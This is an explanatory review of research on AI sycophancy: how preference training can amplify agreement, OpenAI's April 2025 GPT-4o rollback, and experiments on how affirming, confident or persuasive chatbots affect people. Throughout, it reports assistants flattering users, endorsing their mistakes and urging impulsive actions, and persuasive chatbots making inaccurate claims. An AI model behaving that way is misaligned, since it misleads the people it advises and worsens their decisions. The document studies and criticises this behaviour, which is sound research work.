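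Developers usually limit this by penalising the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behavior, but if the penalty is weak, a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the assistant. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will give A 55 per cent of the time when β is 1, 88 per cent when β is 0.1, and 98 per cent when β is 0.05.

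This process doesn't always produce sycophancy. If the woman had said six months, the same answer would have been agreeable and correct, and rewarding it would have done no harm. If raters had valued correctness at 1.2, training would have favoured the correction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses the problem formally (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this training). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises that analysis as showing that whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on whether, among the answers the assistant already gives, those that endorse the user's view tend to score higher.

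This pressure may meet the least resistance on personal questions. A rater can check the arithmetic about the savings but not whether a stranger should resign. If correctness then has no effect on the rating and agreement still adds 1.0 to an answer's score, the agreeable answer will win 73 per cent of comparisons.

### Whether raters really prefer agreement

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that preference training made models more likely to repeat a user's own opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, was the first systematic study across several companies' assistants, and found sycophancy in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when users said they had written it, gave up correct answers when users asked if they were sure, shifted their answers towards users' suggestions, and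 repeated users' mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in a public collection of human choices between answers. They labelled features of the answers and estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. Answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be chosen. Both people and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

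Later work extended the study of sycophancy to advice questions with no answer key. ELEPHANT examined 1,404 personal advice questions from three collections of preference data. The answers raters preferred contained more reassurance and hedging than the ones they rejected, but were no more likely to accept the asker's assumptions or to avoid recommending action. Raters' choices in these data therefore don't directly explain why assistants accept a question's assumptions 90 per cent of the time.

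*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference collections with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences in favour of validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and in those cases developers want raters to prefer it.

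These results are compatible with the worked example, which needs only a small preference for unwarranted agreement. They don't show how much of a given assistant's sycophancy comes from that preference, because companies train on private data as well as public collections and combine raters' choices with other signals. An assistant might also accept a user's assumptions because most of its training examples are helpful answers to the question as asked.

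Checking whether raters agree with one another would not necessarily reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about a different bias, caused by raters' working conditions. When those conditions affect many raters in the same way, their choices are consistent and pass the usual quality checks. The same should hold if most raters mildly prefer answers that agree with the user.

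It is also unclear how much agreement users want. Participants in the experiments that accompanied the *Science* audit rated affirming replies higher in quality, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

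The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

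An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weighting could do this. In it, the main signal scores a correct answer 0.3 points higher than an agreeable one, while users' ratings score the agreeable one 0.5 points higher. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the correct answer leads by 0.14 points. If they make up 40 per cent, the agreeable answer leads by 0.02, and training begins to favour it.

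OpenAI ran several kinds of test before the release:

- Its standard sets of test questions gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". But this hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of the testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

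OpenAI chose to launch because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was badly suited to catching the fault because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to an assistant that agrees with them too much, training will increase the agreement, and the result will then look like an improvement in the trial. Only the expert testers gave any warning, and they had no figures to weigh against the favourable ones.

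By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In its first, shorter public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to a copy on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025). In that post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit all of them. It promised to change its training and system prompts. In the second post, it added that it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat problems with a model's behavior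 as grounds for blocking a release. It also acknowledged that personal advice had become a much more common use than a year earlier and had not been a primary focus.

The episode is good evidence that a company can make an assistant noticeably more sycophantic without intending to, and that users' approval can hide the change. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI gave an early assessment of several changes made together and did not publish a test of each one.

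The problem predated the update. Cheng told VentureBeat that the ELEPHANT tests used a version of GPT-4o from late 2024. That version was among the most sycophantic models tested.

### Where things stand in 2026

The models tested in the *Science* audit and ELEPHANT are now old, and developers have since reported improvements on their own tests. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google described Gemini 3 as less sycophantic than its earlier models. These claims are encouraging, but users can't tell from a relative fall how often the new model would endorse a bad plan. Companies also choose their own tests, so users can't compare different companies' assistants using these figures.

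Some independent evidence suggests that models which work through a problem before answering do better. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project from early 2026, Wang gave ELEPHANT's two-sided conflicts to one such model, DeepSeek R1. It sided with both narrators less often than the other models did. One model is too few to show that reasoning made the difference, because DeepSeek R1 may differ from the others in many ways.

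The broadest recent comparison is a May 2026 paper by Conlon and Schwardmann. For each of the 30 decisions in their experiment, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, they wrote two opening messages that leaned in opposite directions. They sent these 60 messages to 54 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then identified the considerations in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning.

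All 54 models gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. On average, each model also agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version the researchers had told to boost users' confidence in their leanings.

Sycophancy showed no clear trend over time. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the increase from 2024 onwards was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.136). Conlon and Schwardmann calculate that even if that increase were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as their deliberately sycophantic chatbot. The comparison also gives no sign of a general decline, although the companies report large improvements. Both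 could be right, because an assistant might stop endorsing delusions and still give two reasons for investing more and only one for investing less.

The method may also hide some differences between models. The researchers asked for replies of about two sentences, which leaves little room for objections that a longer answer might include. About 24 per cent of replies contained no recognisable consideration on either side, and the researchers scored these as evenly balanced, which pulls every model's score towards the middle. Unlike asking whether you have wronged your sister, most of the decisions were economic exercises that put little of the user's self-image at stake.

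Test results also depend on how researchers access a model. ELEPHANT and the 54-model comparison relied mainly on the interfaces that companies provide for software developers, but most people seeking advice use an app, where the company may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two using 1,000 of ELEPHANT's forum posts and 1,000 of its two-sided conflicts, and reports that they give different results. Tests of the app itself are therefore a better guide to how agreeable ChatGPT is. Conlon and Schwardmann collected one set of replies directly from ChatGPT for this reason, but few published scores are based on the replies that users see.

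## Experiments with a single agreeable conversation

Audits measure how often assistants agree with people, but not how that agreement affects them. Two large experiments published in 2026 had apparently opposite results. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with an affirming chatbot came away surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. In the other, people discussed a decision with an ordinary chatbot, which mostly gave them reasons to do what they already favoured, yet they ended up further from their initial leanings. The results are easier to reconcile given that the two teams compared their chatbots with different things.

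### Quarrels with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot

After auditing 11 models, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes. The researchers adapted the disputes from Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had defended them. Without being told the forum's verdict, each participant read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they were and how willing they would be to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

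In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, while the other disapproved of what they had done.

The table shows the difference between the affirmed and disapproved groups, in points on scales from 1 to 7. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals, which indicate how much the estimates could be off by chance.

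| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
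| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In people's own conflicts, the affirmed group felt about 25 per cent more in the right than the disapproved group and was about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in imagined disputes. Judging by the published percentages, affirmed participants scored a little above 5 out of 7 for feeling in the right in all three experiments, while the disapproved groups scored about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined disputes and 4.2 in the real ones. People who had lived through a quarrel presumably had their own version of events to hold on to when a chatbot told them they were wrong.

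The letters to the other person were consistent with the ratings. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of people in the disapproved groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent in the affirmed groups.

A warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference to how much the replies changed people's judgement of the dispute. Labelling a reply as written by a person or an AI made no detectable difference either, although participants trusted a reply more and rated it higher when they thought a person had written it. Affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

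### What a disapproving comparison leaves open

These experiments compared being affirmed with being told off, so the difference between the groups doesn't show how much of the effect came from affirmation. Suppose a man would have rated himself 4.7 out of 7 for being in the right if he had talked to nobody. An affirming chatbot might raise his rating to 5.2 and a disapproving one might lower it to 4.2. But if he would have rated himself 5.2 to begin with, the same results would mean that affirmation had no effect and disapproval lowered his rating by a full point. The gap between the groups would be one point in both cases.

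Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, which is hard to create when people read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show what happens when a chatbot affirms people instead of criticising them, but not whether people would be better off not asking the chatbot.

It is also unclear who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. Some participants were probably in the right, and a chatbot that talked them out of an apology they didn't owe may have helped them. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants in those disputes had no relationship to lose. In all three experiments, participants said what they would do soon after they read the advice, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

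In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues, whose work includes the three-week trial, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conversations about conflicts. To produce the neutral chatbot's replies, they generated an answer and then had a language model remove any remaining validating language. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

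This suggests that some of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's opinion of their own conduct, but it doesn't show how much. Feeling that you were right isn't the same as blaming somebody else, since two people can both act reasonably and still fall out. And if participants took some of the neutral replies as approval, the study compared two degrees of affirmation and would tend to underestimate the effect of affirmation.

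In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support by 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and for recognising their strengths by 0.73. They also rated it 0.39 higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next, but not reliably higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

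A further experiment asked 592 people about the friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, participants felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, and expected it to take more effort to make that person understand. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers did not measure whether the later conversation took place. But if the woman who wants to leave her insurance job feels that one affirming chat was enough, she may not call the friend who would have asked about her savings.

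### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that talked to no chatbot, which the studies of quarrels lacked. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, who each completed ten of 30 decision tasks. The tasks came from an earlier economics study, so the researchers could not choose tasks to suit their hypothesis. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of a prize to take from a winner and give to a loser. Most choices affected real payments.

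Each task worked as follows:

1. The participant read about the decision and answered two questions to check that they understood it.
2. They said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending a stranger "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing".
3. They either went straight to the decision or first discussed it for about three minutes with a chatbot. Their opening message normally told the chatbot which way they were leaning.
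4. They made the final choice and rated how certain they were that it was the best one for them.

The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and half of the conversations used an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leanings and reasons. The chatbots were sycophantic even without this instruction, as about 62 per cent of the considerations they raised supported the participant's leaning. With the instruction, the figure rose to 77 per cent.

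The researchers then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved each group about 0.1 towards the other, narrowing the gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Adding sycophancy therefore removed most of the movement away from people's leanings, but it did not leave the groups further apart than they were without a chatbot.

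The public goods game, one of the 30 tasks, illustrates how a chatbot can favour a person's leaning and still weaken it. Three strangers each receive $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.2 and divide it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the contributor and $1.20 to the group as a whole. One participant was leaning towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting, but added that everybody would end up with less if they all did so. It calculated several outcomes, and the participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot called their past experience of ungenerous people "a valuable guide" and encouraged them to protect their money. Across the experiment, too, the more one-sided a chatbot's considerations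 were on a task, the less it moved people away from their leanings.

The three minutes of extra thought probably don't explain the narrowing, because conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot lasted just as long and hardly narrowed the gap. A better objection is that three tasks offered only two options. Someone who already leans towards one option can only move towards the other, so even random changes of mind look like moderation. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the overall narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. The effect remained, but the larger figure probably overstates it.

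The effect also varied between tasks, as expected with fewer people on each. The ordinary chatbot moved choices closer together on 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was reasonably clear for only ten. On one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, it seemed to move choices further apart.

Before releasing the results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict them. The experts read short descriptions of the tasks and definitions of sycophancy. About 85 per cent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82 per cent expected its sycophancy to push people further towards their leanings. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would move choices away from people's leanings and that sycophancy would work against this. Since most of the experts expected harm on these tasks, the result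 is hard to dismiss as a product of tasks on which nobody expected it.

### Whether the chatbot improved the decisions

Moving away from a leaning is an improvement only if the leaning was mistaken. Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors on these tasks by 0.12 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic version reduced them by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the analysis. The difference between the two chatbots was not reliable. These small improvements are evidence that people were learning something and not just changing their answers at random.

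The other 23 tasks depended partly on what people wanted. For these, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on how certain participants were that they had made the best choice for themselves. That certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot. They interpret this as a sign that people found the advice informative and made better subjective decisions.

Their own results give a reason to doubt that interpretation. The more sycophantic chatbot offered people fewer considerations against their leanings, yet it raised their certainty by 0.19, clearly more than the ordinary chatbot did. If a chatbot can make people surer by presenting a more one-sided case, greater certainty is poor evidence of a better decision. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle supports the same conclusion.

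A more moderate choice is also not necessarily a better one. In the savings task, one participant leaned towards keeping most of the $1,000 safe. The ordinary chatbot asked how they would feel if the stock fund dropped 15 per cent. They said it would bother them, and the chatbot suggested an 80/20 split. The participant invested exactly $200. That may have been a sensible split that they would have reached on their own, or they may have adopted the first number they were offered. If a chatbot tends to suggest moderate numbers to everyone, people who leaned in opposite directions will make more similar choices, even when their values differ.

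The same could happen to the woman with the insurance job. She and a colleague who wants to stay might both hear that it would be prudent to wait six more months and save another $5,000, and both might agree. Their choices would then be more similar, but they might not have worked out how much security each of them wants.

### Novices with a technical problem

An agreeable assistant may do more harm when the user starts from a mistake and can't recognise bad advice. *Invisible Saboteurs* tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The researchers planted four errors in each of two prediction programs and gave students 10 to 15 minutes to fix each program, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. They encouraged students to write down what they thought was wrong before asking for help, which gave the sycophantic chatbot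 a belief to agree with.

Students achieved on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 per cent with the highly sycophantic one. The latter result was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. Results varied widely among students, but the difference between the chatbots is probably too large to be due to chance.

The students' behavior explains much of the gap. They brought about as many mistaken ideas to each chatbot and followed its advice about equally often. But the highly sycophantic chatbot tended to confirm the mistakes, so students spent far more of their time carrying out useless suggestions. One student asked a question based on a misunderstanding, received code that had nothing to do with the fault, and spent several turns trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

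The researchers gave another language model the solutions, had it identify each student's misconceptions, and passed those misconceptions to both chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot was therefore better at spotting mistakes than an ordinary assistant would be, and the other had explicit instructions to support the user's beliefs. The study shows how much an adviser can harm a novice by confirming errors it could have corrected, but not that ordinary assistants do that much harm.

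Corrections did not always work, either. One student thought that a program with only six input features could not be overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The student rejected the less sycophantic chatbot's correct explanation and later rated the chatbot unreliable. That chatbot made students' confidence match the truth better, but it did not reliably increase the number of correct beliefs they held.

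### Political opinions

Political opinions are harder for an adviser to moderate, because people often hold them firmly and have a stake in keeping them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. They concluded that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people overconfident. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that they also found the chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average, and notes that the work had not yet been peer-reviewed.

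Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same experiments as finding that standard models had no measurable effect on political attitudes, while models told to be more sycophantic, or to oppose the user, sometimes shifted them. On this account, a chatbot built to agree could make someone's politics more extreme.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several respects at once, as the table shows for four of them.

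| Study | What the researchers compared | Subject | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming and disapproving advice | Imagined and real quarrels | Feeling in the right, intention to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, study of blame | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | Conflicts | Blame, perspective-taking |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot, more sycophantic chatbot and no chatbot | 30 mostly economic decisions | Choices, usually with money at stake |
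| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Highly and less sycophantic chatbots | Faulty computer programs | Performance |

The choice of comparison accounts for much of the apparent conflict. The experiments on quarrels compare affirmation with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's headline result compares talking to an ordinary chatbot with having no conversation, so both results could be true. An assistant could help the woman more than no conversation would, and still help her much less than one that challenged her. The two research teams also asked a similar question, whether more agreement leaves people closer to the position they started from, and both found that it does.

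The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot did not change how far apart people's choices were, compared with no chatbot, but it did make people surer, by 0.12 standard deviations, that the right answer lay on the side they had favoured. The *Science* experiments measured how right people felt and what they intended to do, which may shift more easily than a choice with money attached.

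In the woman's case, too, an affirming conversation might leave her surer that she is right to resign without changing when she does it. It would still do some harm if it made her less likely to keep looking for reasons not to resign.

People also have different things at stake in quarrels and economic tasks. In a quarrel, unlike when estimating a tax bill, the person has already done something they may feel the need to defend, and admitting fault means losing some self-respect and perhaps making an awkward phone call. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions closer to people's identity or self-image. They found no reliable difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved decisions such as whether to give money to a stranger, where participants had done nothing wrong beforehand. The estimate for these tasks was also too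 imprecise to show whether the ordinary chatbot made choices more alike.

Perhaps the most useful difference is in the information available to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had the complete rules of each task and could pass them on, so even an agreeable chatbot could work out a payoff or mention a risk. They found that the balance of supporting and opposing considerations predicted people's choices better than agreeable language did, and that flattery predicted them least. In a quarrel, the chatbot doesn't have the other person's side, which is usually the most important missing information. It can suggest that the other person may have seen things differently, but the sycophantic replies in the *Science* experiments were less likely to do even that. They judged the user's conduct and gave the user little with which to check or dispute that judgment.

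The decision to resign falls somewhere between the two. An assistant can work out the woman's budget and point out that resigning may end her health insurance. But it can't tell whether her manager would have agreed to a transfer. It also has only her description of the past two years, so its agreement that she has been badly treated is worth much less than its help with the budget and insurance.

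None of the studies varied the comparison, the outcome, the subject and the kind of advice one at a time, so they can't show how much each contributed. A direct test would recruit people facing a real personal decision, record which way they were leaning, and assign them to an ordinary assistant, a sycophantic one, a neutral one or none. It would then track what they did.

### Whether people prefer agreement

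If people choose the most agreeable assistant, companies have a reason to supply it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people do this with 500 participants, who each described a personal situation they wanted advice about. Participants had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) in random order, and then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

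People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who chose one of the other two to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The sycophantic chatbot seems to have appealed mainly as company, although 45 per cent of people preferred one of the alternatives.

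Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference for extra agreement. After each conversation, they asked participants how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. For a small random share of participants, the answer determined which chatbot they got. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference might be due to chance. These differences are tiny, but they make a strong demand for more sycophancy unlikely.

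The two studies compared different levels of agreeableness. Ibrahim and colleagues offered people an affirming chatbot, a neutral one and one that argued with them. Conlon and Schwardmann offered them an ordinary chatbot that already agreed a good deal and another that agreed even more. The same person could prefer an agreeable adviser to a blunt one and still find a gushing one tiresome. The *Science* experiments fit this pattern, since people trusted affirming chatbots more than disapproving ones and were more inclined to return to them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found roughly the level of agreement that users like best. If so, companies would have no incentive to make assistants more sycophantic, but one that made its assistant less sycophantic might lose users.

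The kind of help people want probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to ask for a chatbot's help on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to ask for it on moral ones. Praise is of little use to somebody who wants a tax bill worked out, but Ibrahim and colleagues asked people for situations like a bad week with a sister, where somebody may want to feel understood before anything else. The woman could want sympathy about her job one evening and a frank assessment of her savings the next, and choose a different chatbot each time.

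People's choices are also a poor guide to what helps them when they can't see the difference. Rathje and colleagues warn of people's "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI, and PsyPost reports that people enjoyed these chatbots because of the validation. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated both chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although one had left their programs almost as faulty as before. But they gave the less sycophantic chatbot more credit for suggesting alternative ideas. In interviews, several said they distrusted an overly agreeable tone, and one would have preferred a rude chatbot. Another had changed ChatGPT's settings to put honesty before validation, but complained that it kept validating.

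## Experiments with confident and persuasive advice

An assistant that disagrees with a person can also change their mind if its advice sounds authoritative. Researchers test this by varying how confident the advice sounds, how long it is or how well it is argued, and recording whether people follow it. Because following advice is often sensible, researchers need to measure both how much people rely on it and whether they rely on it when they should.

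### Measuring reliance on advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman with the insurance job guesses that a repair business would take 6 months to cover her rent. An assistant says 16 months, and she settles on 12. She has moved 6 of the 10 months towards the advice, so its weight is 0.6. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice, 1 if she had adopted it completely, and negative if she had moved away from it.

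Whether 0.6 is too much depends on how good the two estimates are. If neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination uses this weight:

best weight = (her typical error)² ÷ [(her typical error)² + (the assistant's typical error)²]

If the two are equally accurate, she should move halfway toward the assistant's estimate. If she is typically off by 4 months and the assistant by 2, the best weight on its estimate is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, so at 0.6 she relied on it too little. If those errors are reversed, the best weight is 0.2 and she relied on it far too much.

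Many questions have a right answer but no answer halfway between the person's and the assistant's. For these, researchers look at the cases where the two disagree. In an invented example, a person answers 100 questions, sees an assistant's advice on each, and answers again.

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
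| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

Two rates describe how well this person used the advice:

- The switching rate is how often people move to correct advice when they were wrong. Here it is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent.
- The keeping rate is how often people hold on to a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Here it is 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent.

The person's accuracy rose from 55 to 70 per cent, but somebody who copied the assistant every time would also have scored 70, with a switching rate of 100 per cent and a keeping rate of zero. If the person had kept 80 per cent of their correct answers, they would have scored 76 and beaten the assistant.

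Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will accept both equally often, so their rates of accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice will add up to about 100 per cent. The rates in the example add up to 120, which indicates a slight ability to tell them apart. Both rates can be measured only when the right answer is known, and it isn't known for a question like whether to resign.

### Length and stated confidence

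*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurate three language models were with how accurate people believed them to be. The researchers showed 301 Americans exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They also calculated the model's own confidence from the probability it assigned to that answer, which users don't normally see.

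People consistently overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling which answers to doubt. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's confidence was higher for the correct one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to their reliability, but their explanations did not convey it to people.

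The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of the exam questions right. People used to better answers could reasonably have expected more. But that would not explain why people were so bad at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in one that was worded as sure. They were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when there was no explanation. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words didn't help people judge whether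 an answer was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, people were more confident in the correct one in 54 per cent of pairs with long explanations, compared with 57 per cent when the output contained only an answer and a level of certainty.

In the exam experiments, participants then chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model had been right 39 per cent of the time. Since the models were right about half the time overall, these figures imply that people followed roughly 78 per cent of the wrong answers and 86 per cent of the correct ones. The researchers didn't collect answers before showing the advice, so it isn't possible to calculate the switching and keeping rates.

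These participants followed 78 per cent of the model's wrong answers, but they had little other information. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33 per cent of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always copying it. Their clearer mistake was being too confident in the answers, which matters when people can check elsewhere or put off the decision.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its own probabilities justify. Preference training may reward detailed explanations because people like them. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and the text most likely to follow "the answer is A" is an argument for A. The study didn't test either idea.

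### Persuasion by volume of information

A fluent explanation can make people trust an answer even when the model hasn't been told to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that were told which position to argue for. The 76,977 participants, all adults in Britain, each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and then rated it again. The study covered 19 language models and 707 issues.

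In a typical version of the experiment, the conversation moved people about 9 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with a control group. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points. Simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3 points. Some techniques designed by psychologists and campaigners, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than that instruction. Giving the chatbot information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their initial view, added less than half a point on average.

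Across the strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. But chatbots that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. The researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the figure was 62 per cent when instructed to use facts and 78 per cent when given other instructions. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

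The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, and look more like a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

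In a later set of four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled people. The 6,923 participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. On political issues, the AI moved them about 13 points, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders did less well:

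| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
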